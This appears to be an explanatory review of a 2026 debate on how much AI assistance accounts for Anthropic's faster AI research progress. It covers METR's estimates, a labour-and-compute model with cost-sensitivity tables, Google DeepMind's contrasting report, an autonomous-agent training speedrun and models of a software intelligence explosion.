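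Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of a fourfold gain in labour, which is help worth as much as having technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold in October. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's engineers also wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

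In spring 2026, Todd considered a 1.6-fold productivity gain more likely, which would speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). He thought an unusually large training run might explain Mythos Preview, but METR's findings on training compute count against that explanation for the longer trend.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's own share is less than half. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but he thinks it overlooked the compute used for experiments. His model comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

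$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times R^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $R$ is research compute. Suppose AI makes every researcher $K$ times as productive. Each extra chip is now worth more, because there are more ideas to test. Its value is proportional to $K^{0.55}R^{-0.55}$, so if chips always cost the same, the company should buy more until $R$ has also grown $K$-fold.

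If productivity doubles, for example, AI alone speeds up software progress by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. Doubling research compute as well brings the factor to 2. In logarithmic terms, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

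The weakest assumption is that chips always cost the same. A company that wants more research compute has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If each doubling of $R$ multiplies the cost of the next chip by $m$, the company buys less, and AI's share of the combined gain becomes

$$\frac{0.55+\gamma}{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log_2 m$$

| Rise in marginal cost per doubling | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
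|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli stresses that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to account for 80% of the combined gain. But a 15% rise would be enough to bring AI's share of the whole acceleration back to half, and costs may well rise that fast, given how expensive short-term compute became in 2026. The conclusion that AI's share is less than half is therefore shaky, although research compute keeps a noticeable share in every row.

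His other checks hold up better. If labour and compute can't easily replace each other, AI's share of the combined gain stays below 75% even if marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. One researcher told METR that staff were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits that case. A higher exponent for labour would favour METR, but AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which points to a lower one. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research, but AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment a year after the acceleration began.

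Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from a measurement, and only growth above the earlier trend would explain an acceleration. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, but the share spent on research is not public. Figures for research compute before and after October 2025 would do much to settle the matter.

METR may also have credited AI with the extra experiments because nobody could have programmed them all without it. The two estimates would then measure different things. Without AI, Anthropic would lose the benefit of much of the added compute, while a limit on research compute would remove part of the speed-up even if AI kept improving. Tadepalli favours regulations that restrict research compute because of this second effect. Compute also matters in Cotra's version of the model, where making methods improve three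 times as fast takes a ninefold gain in productivity if research compute stays on trend, but only a threefold gain if compute triples too.

The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

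### Other developers

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but at first this was almost entirely due to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025.

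Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. Three of four measures sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits. A late switch to reinforcement learning would give Anthropic a faster but steady pace, whereas AI assistance should speed up progress further as the models improve. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell these two explanations apart.

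Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

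Google's report shows that a company can automate most of its coding without an obvious change in the pace of progress. It doesn't contradict METR, because the two companies use different indices and may use AI differently in research. Google's account has also shifted. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

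### Autonomous attempts to speed up a training run

Company-wide figures mix AI's work with that of thousands of people. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* isolates AI's contribution by letting agents do the research alone. In 153 runs, 18 models tried to improve the optimiser so that a small language model needed fewer training steps. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The table shows the best run for some of the models, with progress as a share of that 690-step gap.

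| Model | Fewest steps | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the end | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% | 292 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 19% | 36% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 13% | 20% | 194 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 8% | 185 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap, so progress doesn't depend only on the number of experiments. But Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, when it had time to run many more experiments. Both results fit a model in which ideas and experiments each limit what the other can achieve.

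No agent beat the human record. The agents may also have had a head start, since people have published many of their improvements for this contest. But some runs were still going when Prime Intellect published the scores, and none used OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models. It is harder to know whether such gains carry over to large models, where testing an idea takes far more compute.

### Can AI labour replace compute?

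*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a wide split among experts. Some expect a loop in which AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, until several years of progress happen in a single year. Others expect the difficulty of finding new ideas or the shortage of compute to stop this loop.

Much depends on how easily labour can stand in for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, 100 times as much labour with the same research compute makes software progress 12.6 times as fast. Economists also use formulas in which the inputs are harder to substitute, such as

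$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{0.55/L + 0.45/R}$$

with both inputs starting at 1. Here, 10 times the labour doubles the pace, 100 times the labour makes it 2.2 times as fast, and no amount of labour can do better than that. If this were the right formula, Anthropic could not have made its methods improve three times as fast without more research compute. Anyone who believes in a speed-up that large must therefore accept either that Anthropic added a lot of research compute or that labour can replace it fairly well.

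Even with easy substitution, the loop might fade. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version of their model that includes labour:

$$\text{growth rate of } A \propto \frac{L^{\alpha\lambda}\,E^{(1-\alpha)\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of labour in research and $1-\alpha$ the weight of experimental compute. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling the efficiency of the methods lets the same chips do twice as much AI labour. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$. Progress keeps accelerating if $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, and slows down if it is smaller.

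Past progress gives a rough idea of whether the loop fades or takes off. This example uses $\alpha = 0.55$, fivefold annual growth in research compute and an illustrative 1.5-fold annual growth in research staff. If methods improved threefold a year, $\alpha\lambda/\beta$ is about 0.64 and the loop fades. If they improved tenfold, it is about 1.34 and the loop takes off. The threshold is a 5.6-fold annual improvement, in the middle of the range of existing estimates. Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress is therefore enough to leave the question open, even without disagreement about how well AI can do research.

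Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra points out that a compounding speed-up, simply extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. The loop in the formula requires AI to do all the research, so today's speed-up is weak evidence that the speed-up would continue.

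In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. Their view is compatible with either side of the argument about compute, because a company can have a much better model long before its customers have reorganised their work around it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so even if Anthropic's rate of progress on those has doubled, progress on other work may have sped up much less.
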